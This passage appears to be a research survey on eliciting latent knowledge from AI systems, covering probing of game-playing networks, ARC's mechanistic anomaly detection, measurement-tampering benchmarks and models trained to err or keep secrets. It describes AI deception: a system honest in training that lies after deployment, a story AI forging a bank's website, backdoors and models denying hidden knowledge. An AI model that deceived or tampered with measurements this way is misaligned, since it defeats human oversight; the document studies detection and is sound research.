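Vafa and colleagues found similar results when they tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the numbers at the other points. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

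These results weaken the assumption that a good predictor contains the physics we would look for. They don't show that force is missing from the activations, because nobody examined them. An accurate predictor must carry enough information to calculate many Newtonian quantities. For example, an orbit's size and period determine the star's mass. But the network may never have calculated these quantities, and a direct translator can read out only what the predictor has already inferred. The reporter would have to calculate anything else itself.

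### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on networks trained to predict legal Othello moves. The board position replaces the Newtonian state, and each made-up task gives every position a random label of 0 or 1. One score measures whether a network gives the same answer for the same position reached by different routes, and the other measures whether it gives different answers for different positions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The trained transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training on 20 million games had therefore not made the transformer more likely to use the position in new tasks, and the trained transformer did worse on the second score.

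To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board. It often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves. They then compared pairs of different positions. The transformer's score for telling positions apart was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network they tested scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. The networks seem to partly merge positions that allow the same next moves.

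This result is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' 99.6% because the two experiments measure different things. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples to find where the network represented the board, while each of Vafa and colleagues' tasks provided 100. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer on an ordinary task that depends on the position, deciding which colour has more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an untrained one. So the information about the board does help once there are enough examples to find it, but the network doesn't use the board by default when learning a new task. The inductive bias test was also quite narrow, since it used only 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders.

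Merging distinct states matters more when they differ by a bribe than when they are positions on a game board. Suppose a network is trained only to predict the rating Alice gives. Alice says 9 whether she likes the office or her colleague has paid her, so training puts little pressure on the network to distinguish the two cases. If it merges them completely, no reporter can recover the difference, because the network no longer represents it. But a planner that used this network would still choose plan B. This failure falls outside the problem Christiano and colleagues pose, because the model doesn't represent the bribe. A network that also had to predict the colleague's bank balance and what Alice tells her friends would have to keep the two cases separate. Training a model to predict more things may therefore make it more likely to represent the facts we want, though it does nothing to translate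 them.

### Human concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This result supports the hope that capable systems converge on concepts people already have.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and good outposts for knights, on positions labelled by experts. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically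 fallen to 50–65%, not far above guessing. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

That may be right, but a linear probe also did badly on the Othello model, where the information turned out to be present under another description. The deep layers might also drop a concept once it is no longer needed for choosing a move. A more flexible probe could in principle help to decide between these explanations, but the one Lomasov and colleagues tried did worse than the simple ones even on ordinary positions, at 57–67%. A flexible probe should be able to find at least as much as a simple one, so there were probably too few labelled positions to train it properly.

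Their other experiment used Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. They had experts label 240 positions from Chess960 games with the same six concepts. Probes trained only on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions, by 4 to 11 percentage points for the best method, depending on the concept. A knight outpost means the same thing in both games, so a probe can become less reliable in unfamiliar situations even when the concept hasn't changed. But the network also plays much worse at Chess960, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the network rather than the probe.

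### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

All of these experiments start with a human concept and look for it in a network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and rates them. To find concepts without having to specify them first, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones that branched off at various points. They looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights on the activations in one layer, that made the weighted sum higher throughout the preferred continuation than in the inferior ones, or lower for plans that work by avoiding something. They favoured vectors that used as few activations as possible, and ignored pairs of continuations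 that AlphaZero rated about equally.

To decide where to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network and measured how many independent directions each layer's activations covered. They did this for AlphaZero's own games and for games between grandmasters. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered more directions, although the positions themselves were not more varied by the same measure. The researchers took this as a sign that those layers might contain ideas missing from human play.

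A search like this produces many useless vectors, so each one had to pass two further tests. First, it had to be *teachable*, meaning that another AI agent that didn't already have the concept improved faster at playing such positions after seeing examples of it. Second, it had to be *novel*, meaning that it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

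In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This eases the attack and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such description oversimplifies it.

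Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), gives the share of puzzles on which each player found AlphaZero's choice:

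| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. The percentages look like fractions of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the third player solved two more puzzles than before and the fourth just one more. The study compares players only with their own earlier scores, so practice or a slightly easier second set of puzzles could explain part of the change.

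It is also unclear how much the players learned about each concept, because a puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. A player who noticed that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet regrouping to an obvious attack could score better without understanding why it works in a particular position. The grandmasters' comments did suggest that they understood and appreciated the plans, and players this strong are probably the best judges available. But the result is a modest improvement in four exceptional players, which does not establish a general method for learning what a network knows.

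### Concepts nobody has labelled

Except for the AlphaZero study, every experiment here needed someone to name the concept first. For example, Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that had just changed colour, and it worked well, but they had to think to test for it. Vafa and colleagues accept the same limit for their test, which can compare a network with a world model only after somebody has specified one. They want future work to construct the network's implicit world model automatically. Probes for truth in language models also need labels or a substitute for them.

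This makes successful probes hard to interpret. Suppose a network uses 1,000 internal quantities, people can label 50 concepts, and probes find 48 of them. The success rate is 96%, but we learn almost nothing from it about the other 950 or so quantities. The 50 concepts aren't a random sample either, because people label what they can recognise, and recognisable quantities are likely to be easier to translate. Failed probes are also hard to interpret, because the label may be wrong and the network may still have the information, as the first Othello probes showed.

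Having labels for some cases of a concept doesn't fully solve this. Like the bribery rule fitted to documented payments, a probe trained on known bribes might miss those that leave no evidence. The Chess960 experiment adds to this worry, because accuracy fell when only the back rank was shuffled. Well-hidden bribes may differ from known ones by much more, and unlike the Chess960 positions, they would have no expert labels with which to detect the probe's failure.

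The AlphaZero method looks more promising for unfamiliar concepts because it uses the system's own preferences instead of labels. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post about the study, connects it with Collin Burns's argument that methods without labels should also work on superhuman systems. The employer could similarly compare the activations under plan B with those under the plans that the planner rejected. The resulting vector might correspond to bribery, but it might equally correspond to Alice saying 9, which is what the planner was searching for.

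Schut and colleagues could leave the interpretation to the grandmasters, who can see everything that matters in a chess position. The grandmasters and the model share the same pieces and rules, and differ only in their strategic ideas. But an employer who saw ten of the planner's top-ranked plans as arrangements of atoms would need a way to recognise payments before learning anything from the examples.

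## Detecting an unusual cause without translating the model

An employer who can't find a bribe in the simulator might still notice that a rating of 9 came about in an unusual way. The employer collects cases where people praised the office because they liked it, works out why the simulator predicts those ratings, and checks whether the same reasons explain the rating under a new plan. They wouldn't explain the 9 under plan B, because that rating depends on an envelope of cash, and the employer can see this without a bridging rule for bribery. The Alignment Research Center shifted almost entirely to this idea in 2022.

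This requires a definition of the reason for a prediction. The center uses *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity from what is known about its structure. Later arguments can overturn them. A proof would be the clearest kind of reason, but nobody expects to prove much about the behaviour of a large model.

### How often two events coincide

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule of thumb that mathematicians already use. When they know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they treat the events as independent and multiply the probabilities.

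Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number close to x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But the two events are related, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known links cut the doubled estimate by about a third, leaving about 8,250 pairs, 32% more than the first estimate. The actual number is 8,169.

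The same multiplication also predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument is therefore a best guess based on the links people have noticed so far.

Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, an estimator always gives a number and revises it when it receives another argument. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six. They also expect valid new arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse. In support of the approach, they guess that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75%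 of the open problems in Wikipedia's number theory category, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

### Checking whether the usual reason applies

Christiano described how to use such arguments in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). *Mechanistic anomaly detection* has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which a good-looking result was genuine.
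2. Find a heuristic argument for why the model so often predicts that result in these cases, in terms of the model's weights and its typical inputs.
3. Take a new case in which the model predicts the same result, and check whether the argument accounts for it.
4. Treat the case as suspicious if the argument doesn't.

In the vault, the camera normally shows a steady picture because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even a copy accurate to the last atom would count as suspicious, because the atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas this time somebody replaced them all with others in the same arrangement.

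Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing inside the model. An office with purple walls is an unusual input, but if Alice likes it because she is warm there, the simulator computes her rating in the usual way. A bribe could change her rating of a very ordinary office, and the simulator would then compute that rating in an unusual way.

### Finding a glider

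*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives Christiano's example of looking for a high-level pattern in a system whose low-level rules are simple and fully known. The pattern is a *glider*, five live cells that move one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists don't know the rules and see only two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each cell is alive on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were unrelated, 0.0001% of steps would have A alive and B alive exactly 100 steps later. The scientists find that 0.01% do, 100 times as many. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model to predict the readings.

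Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and then applies the real rules for 1,000 steps. The crudest heuristic argument treats the cells as independent. It predicts that 5% will be alive after one step and about 0.75% after two, and it predicts no link between A and B.

The estimate improves if the argument includes a specific chain of events. A glider's five cells appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and the squares ahead of them are empty. The rules then carry the glider through A and, 100 steps later, through B. Including this chain raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for unrelated cells and within a factor of three of the rate the scientists observed.

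When the model next predicts a reading at A and another at B 100 steps later, a program can check whether those five cells appeared in the model's grid and nothing blocked them. If so, a glider caused the readings. Otherwise, they were a coincidence or had another cause. The scientists can run this check without knowing what a glider looks like.

The example leaves out the hardest step, finding the argument, since Christiano already knew about gliders and wrote the argument himself. He hopes that programs will eventually find such arguments in large networks, but thinks there is a good chance that this will be impossible.

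### Bribes in the trusted data

If some of the trusted ratings came from bribes, a full explanation of those ratings will include bribery, and a new bribe will look normal. Christiano proposes choosing a threshold, ε, above the share of bad cases in the trusted data. The detector checks every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted results, and flags a new case if any of these parts fails to account for it.

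Here is how this might work in the office, with invented shares and on the simplifying assumption that each rating has one cause:

| Reason for a high rating | Share of trusted high ratings | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable office | 80% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Pleasant colleagues | 17.5% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Recent holiday | 2% | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
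| Bribe | 0.5% | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |

The employer doesn't have to know which reason is the bribe, or even that bribery is one of the reasons. But too low a threshold lets bribes through, and too high a threshold also flags people just back from holiday.

The best way to put a limit on the number of bribes without being able to detect them is probably to use ratings from before anyone searched for plans. In the original example, only one random plan in 1,000 contained a bribe, and bribes became common only because the search selected them. Even in the older ratings, bribes would make up a larger share of the high ratings than of the plans. If one honest plan in ten earned a high rating, for instance, about 1% of the high ratings would come from bribes. Old ratings would not help if bribery was already widespread in the office.

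The detector also needs a restriction on which parts of the explanation it may use. Every new case has some feature that is rare in the trusted data, such as the exact minute when Alice answers. An argument that applied only to other minutes would still explain nearly all the trusted ratings but not the new one, so the detector would flag every new case. Christiano hopes to prevent this by starting from a single argument and letting the detector drop steps from it but not add conditions. He has no general definition of a step that would guarantee this.

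### When the unusual cause is a good one

A harmless cause can also be new. Suppose the planner proposes a ventilation system unlike anything in the trusted data, and Alice gives the office a 9 because it really is more comfortable. If the explanation of the trusted ratings includes radiators and sunlight as the sources of her comfort, the detector may flag the ventilation as well as the bribe. Similarly, a *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing real gliders in an unusual way, and the detector would probably reject them.

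Christiano considers this a more severe problem than false alarms about rare but familiar causes. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, another researcher at the center, treats relating anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the method's core problems. A reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* commented that the typical important case looks more like wanting to do things for unusual reasons. The objection is strong for a planner, because people would use one largely to find plans they would not have thought of.

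The objection is weaker if people only need a warning. Christiano imagines an AI system that predicts honestly during training in order to be deployed, then gives false answers afterward. If the detector flagged the change, people could shut the system down and retrain it, even if they also had to investigate some harmless cases. A warning would not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous, or where people still couldn't tell the right answer after the alarm.

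For planning, Christiano proposes using two measurements to identify the fact they have in common. Suppose the employer also records whether Alice takes off her coat. In the trusted cases, her comfort affects both the coat and the rating, so any argument for why they are correlated has to include comfort. The detector now considers only arguments that explain this correlation and also explain each measurement separately in the new case. It then checks whether any of these arguments leaves the agreement between the two new measurements unexplained.

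With the new ventilation, explaining either measurement requires the step from ventilation to comfort. The usual steps from comfort then explain why the rating and the coat agree, so the detector accepts the plan. Suppose instead that a colleague pays Alice both to say 9 and to take off her coat. The payment can explain each action in an argument that doesn't use it to explain why they agree, so the detector flags the plan.

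The proposal depends heavily on the choice of measurements. If the second measurement were an anonymous survey, the rating and the survey might both depend on Alice's decision to praise the office. The detector could then accept anything that led to this decision, including a bribe. Christiano isn't sure the proposal will work even with good measurements, and in 2022 the center had mostly set the proposal aside until it could define an explanation more clearly.

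### Causes that a detector can't separate

Two quite different causes can lead to almost the same computation. A quick test for whether an odd number n is prime is to divide 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n and see whether the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes, by Fermat's little theorem, but so does 2,047, which is 23 × 89. It passes because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047, and 2,046 is a multiple of 11. A program that runs this test does the same kind of arithmetic in both cases and never works out whether n is prime. To tell the cases apart, a detector would have to check separately whether n is prime. There are fast ways to do that, but there may be no fast way to distinguish the mechanisms in a large network.

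A cause can also be too small to separate from tampering. Christiano imagines a model with a billion equally important reasons for objects to stay where they are. If ε is one in a billion, the detector can drop any one of these reasons, so it can't tell tampering from a case that depends on that reason. He thinks people could handle this by making the trusted data cleaner and lowering ε, or by asking the planner for plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

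He also points out that the known examples in which explanations seem too hard to find may be just as hard for other methods, because gradient descent might fail to learn a direct translator in them even from correct labels. This is a fair defence of anomaly detection against the alternatives, but it doesn't give the employer a way to find the bribe.

Christiano suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*, hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when its input contains a particular trigger. The researcher who inserts the backdoor knows which cases it affects, so anyone can check the detector's answers. The Alignment Research Center has since studied a formal version of backdoor detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Christiano thought that experiments like the backdoor tests were better research targets than the full problem, because existing models already contained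 mechanisms that were hard to tell apart, but those models did not yet pose hard versions of the translation problem.

### Experiments with tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created four sets of test cases for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In each case, several measurements are meant to show whether one claim is true. The measurements are always correct in the trusted cases, but in the untrusted cases they can all be positive when the claim is false, and the training data doesn't show when this happens.

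| Dataset | How the measurements mislead | Training cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program removes the diamond but makes the vault's description still contain the word "Diamond". | 25,000 in each of eight versions | Four methods beat the simple baselines. |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story misses its profit target and forges a bank's website. | 3,825 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect. |
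| Text properties | Edits made for other reasons give a text the features that should show that a certain condition holds. | 5,313 | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on the true answers. |
| Function correctness | A program passes all its tests but is wrong. | 113,560 | No method did better than the baselines. |

Roger and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first trained each model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true answers. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

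The method that did best on the stories and the text properties learns from failed tampering. If an AI system forges the bank's website but fails to tamper with the telephone line, the website shows a profit and the bank's staff deny it over the phone. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed. They hoped it would also respond when the tampering fooled every measurement. In the office, this would mean learning to recognise bribery from months when the colleague paid Alice but forgot to pay the person at the next desk.

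A second method trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, which include both genuine and fake successes. The fakes might then look less like the trusted successes than the genuine untrusted ones do. This method is closer to the original idea of looking for an unusual cause, and it also beat the baselines on the stories and the text properties.

It is unclear how well the methods did on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues say in their results section that no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary table and discussion they say that the best methods nearly matched it.

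The poor results on the other datasets may have had several causes. The models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive with an AUROC of 0.93 for the diamonds and 0.91 for the stories, but only 0.75 for the text properties and 0.80 for the functions. A model that predicts the measurements badly may not represent the tampering at all. The text property and function datasets also contain no clear evidence of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods or the datasets were at fault, though they expected these methods to fail in some important cases anyway.

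The researchers made the misleading cases in advance, so nobody in these experiments was trying to avoid detection. A planner choosing among thousands of plans, however, would tend to choose ones that a detector missed. The probes are also only a rough substitute for the method in Christiano's proposal, because they find patterns in the activations but don't show how the model reached its prediction.

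### A good detector and a large search

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested anomaly detection on language models that make systematic errors only when the prompt contains the name "Bob". They trained a detector on the models' normal activations, and it flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

An AUROC of 0.94 is a good score, but it would not protect the employer very well from a large search. Suppose the detector's scores for honest plans and for bribes follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that rejects 1% of honest plans then catches about 45% of bribes. If one plan in 1,000 contains a bribe, a search through 10,000 plans will still choose a bribe 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.995% with no detector. If the employer rejects half of the honest plans, the detector catches about 98.6% of bribes, and the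 chance of choosing one falls to about 13%. A strict threshold could therefore be very useful where honest plans are plentiful. But this calculation assumes the bribes the search finds are no harder to detect than the others.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the original experiment, got less encouraging results in a larger test published in 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, which covered many kinds of activations and ways of scoring them. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. An employer who can't check the answers would have no obvious way to know which detector to trust on a new task.

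The test also makes detection easier because the name "Bob" appears only in the abnormal cases, so a detector might respond to the name instead of to how the model works out its answer. As EleutherAI explains in a later research update, Bob follows an unreliable rule that sometimes gives the right answer, so even a perfect detector would flag some true answers, as in the ventilation problem.

### Explaining networks with random weights

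By 2025, the Alignment Research Center had changed its immediate goal to beating random sampling at estimating what networks will do, according to its *Competing with sampling*. *Sampling* means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The center's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that any quantity people can estimate by sampling, they can estimate at least as well by working from the network's structure, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research.

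This matters most for rare events. If a model produces a bribe on one input in a million, 10,000 random runs have a 99% chance of showing none. An argument that traces probabilities through the model, as the twin-prime estimate does through the integers, might still give the right rate. It would also show which parts of the computation produce the bribes, information that an anomaly detector needs.

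The clearest progress so far is on untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a way to estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights without running it. For networks with wide layers, the estimate is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice. But the method breaks down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the center to improve it. According to the contest page, methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

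A method for random weights is still far from explaining why a trained model predicts that Alice will say 9. A network learns about offices and people through training, so one with random weights knows nothing about them. But the work provides a much clearer test of progress than the 2022 proposal did, because anyone can compare an estimate with the results of running the network.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that earlier public overviews leave out much of what ARC now considers central. Christiano gave his own view in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, when he came back as executive director. The current plan is to explain a network's behaviour during training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it based on those predictions. He still believes explanations would make it possible to train models according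 to the causes of what they predict, which was the aim of the glider example. But ARC has done little recent work on this because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

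## Reading hidden knowledge out of language models

Knowledge should be easier to read out of language models than out of the atom-by-atom office simulator, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Keeping track of a bribe helps a model predict what comes next in a story about one, and the story often uses the word "bribe". So many of the model's internal quantities probably match concepts that already have names, and training has connected those names to the rest of what the model represents. In the office simulator, only the sound of Alice's voice had such a connection.

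Text poses its own difficulty because its writers include experts, liars and people who are simply wrong, and a model that predicts all of them needs some way to represent what each would say. A quantity in the activations that seems to mean "somebody bribed Alice" might be what the model relies on in its other predictions, what a typical reader would believe, or what one character in the text thinks. In many of these experiments, researchers therefore plant the knowledge themselves and test whether a method can recover it.

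### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a quantity in the activations that behaves the way truth should. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1. They expected few other quantities in a language model to have this property. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has four steps:

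1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the trivial difference in how the texts end.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that the answer is true. Call these p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".
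4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average over all questions of (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from getting a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. For the question "Are cats mammals?", four possible probes would have these losses:

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
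| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ to get its final answer. The average is 0.85 for the first probe, meaning yes, and 0.15 for the last, meaning no. The two probes have the same loss, so the method can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and reported the more accurate one.

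The probes were tested on six models and ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of those sets. Across the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted so that each answer came up equally often) and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels.

A more relevant test for hidden knowledge put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, copied the mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations seem to have still encoded right answers that the model no longer gave. But most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, so this evidence comes from a single model.

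### Bananas, sheds and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is no lower for a probe that tracks truth than for one that tracks any other property dividing the questions into two groups. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 questions into two groups, and each has a corresponding probe with zero loss.

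A linear probe can't express most of these divisions because the activations don't contain them in a usable form, so the proof doesn't show what the method will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues expected it to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, and they tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods without labels had all been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods, and many of the contrast-consistent probes, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

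Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the next experiment inserted the opinion of a fictional film expert (also called Alice), who liked or disliked each film at random. The probes' outputs matched her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt never stated the expert's view of that text. It showed her answering correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer about companies, as she would have, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly still gave the right answers.

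Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found the network's representation of the expert's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe isn't detecting whether the review itself is positive or negative.

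More consistency conditions might exclude arbitrary features such as the presence of the word "banana", but they are unlikely to exclude people's beliefs. A person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, and Farquhar and colleagues expect models of internet text to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people because these are useful for prediction. A human simulator would satisfy the same conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages, the second step of the method, removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

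Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. Their success helps only with questions people can already answer, so the next step is to establish how far such probes can be trusted on other questions.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed models that make errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt, mainly to study how to read hidden knowledge out of language models. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and gave Bob a plausible mistaken rule for each. For example, he thinks the first digit of a sum should be one higher, so he rejects 31 + 24 = 55 and accepts 31 + 24 = 65. He also thinks that every city east of Greenwich, including Sydney, is in the northern hemisphere. They fine-tuned eight models on each set to give Bob's answers when the prompt contained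 his name and correct answers when it contained another name. This produced 96 models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts where the model answers correctly, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 (guessing scores 0.5). A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels scored 0.87 on hard questions in the truthful prompts. The best probes recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, they recovered 89%.

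This is some of the best evidence so far on which solution training finds when two fit the data equally well. In the truthful prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can fit the labels by learning either one. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes learned to predict the output and so repeated Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on familiar questions as at the best layer, a rule that doesn't require knowing the answers to any hard questions.

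However, the experiment can't distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for what a well-informed person would say, because people know the correct answer to every question in it. The fine-tuning also taught the models to give correct answers in the truthful prompts, which may have made the truth unusually easy to read. And the averages hide large differences between tasks. The best kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

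An average AUROC of 0.79 would also be of limited use to Alice's employer. Under the same assumptions as for the anomaly detector, an employer who rejected half of the honest plans would still choose a bribe about 72% of the time when searching through 10,000 plans.

Methods without labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used the same easy questions. Its main attraction is that it can also use hard questions, since it doesn't need their answers, but it recovered only 15% with them. Usefully, it rarely learned to copy the model's output, and Mallen and colleagues suggest that combining this tendency with labels might work better than either alone.

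### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hide a secret word, whereas Bob's models make mistakes but don't hide anything. The model plays Taboo, giving hints about the word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to work it out from examples of hints. Both ordinary prompting and tools that read the activations recovered the word.

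The same group tried a harder version in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They added a model that follows an instruction encoded as a string of characters in Base64 and never reveals it. Another model gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender. In each trial, a smaller language model acting as an auditor tries to guess the secret.

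Some auditors received information from inside the network. The *logit lens*, for example, applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer, to show which words they already make likely. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Other auditors worked without internal information, using tricks such as starting the model's reply ("My secret is:") and letting the model finish the sentence.

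When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the tricks revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Using the model's internal information also helped with both, but less. None of the methods did well on the Taboo word, though asking the model to finish the sentence in another language improved the results.

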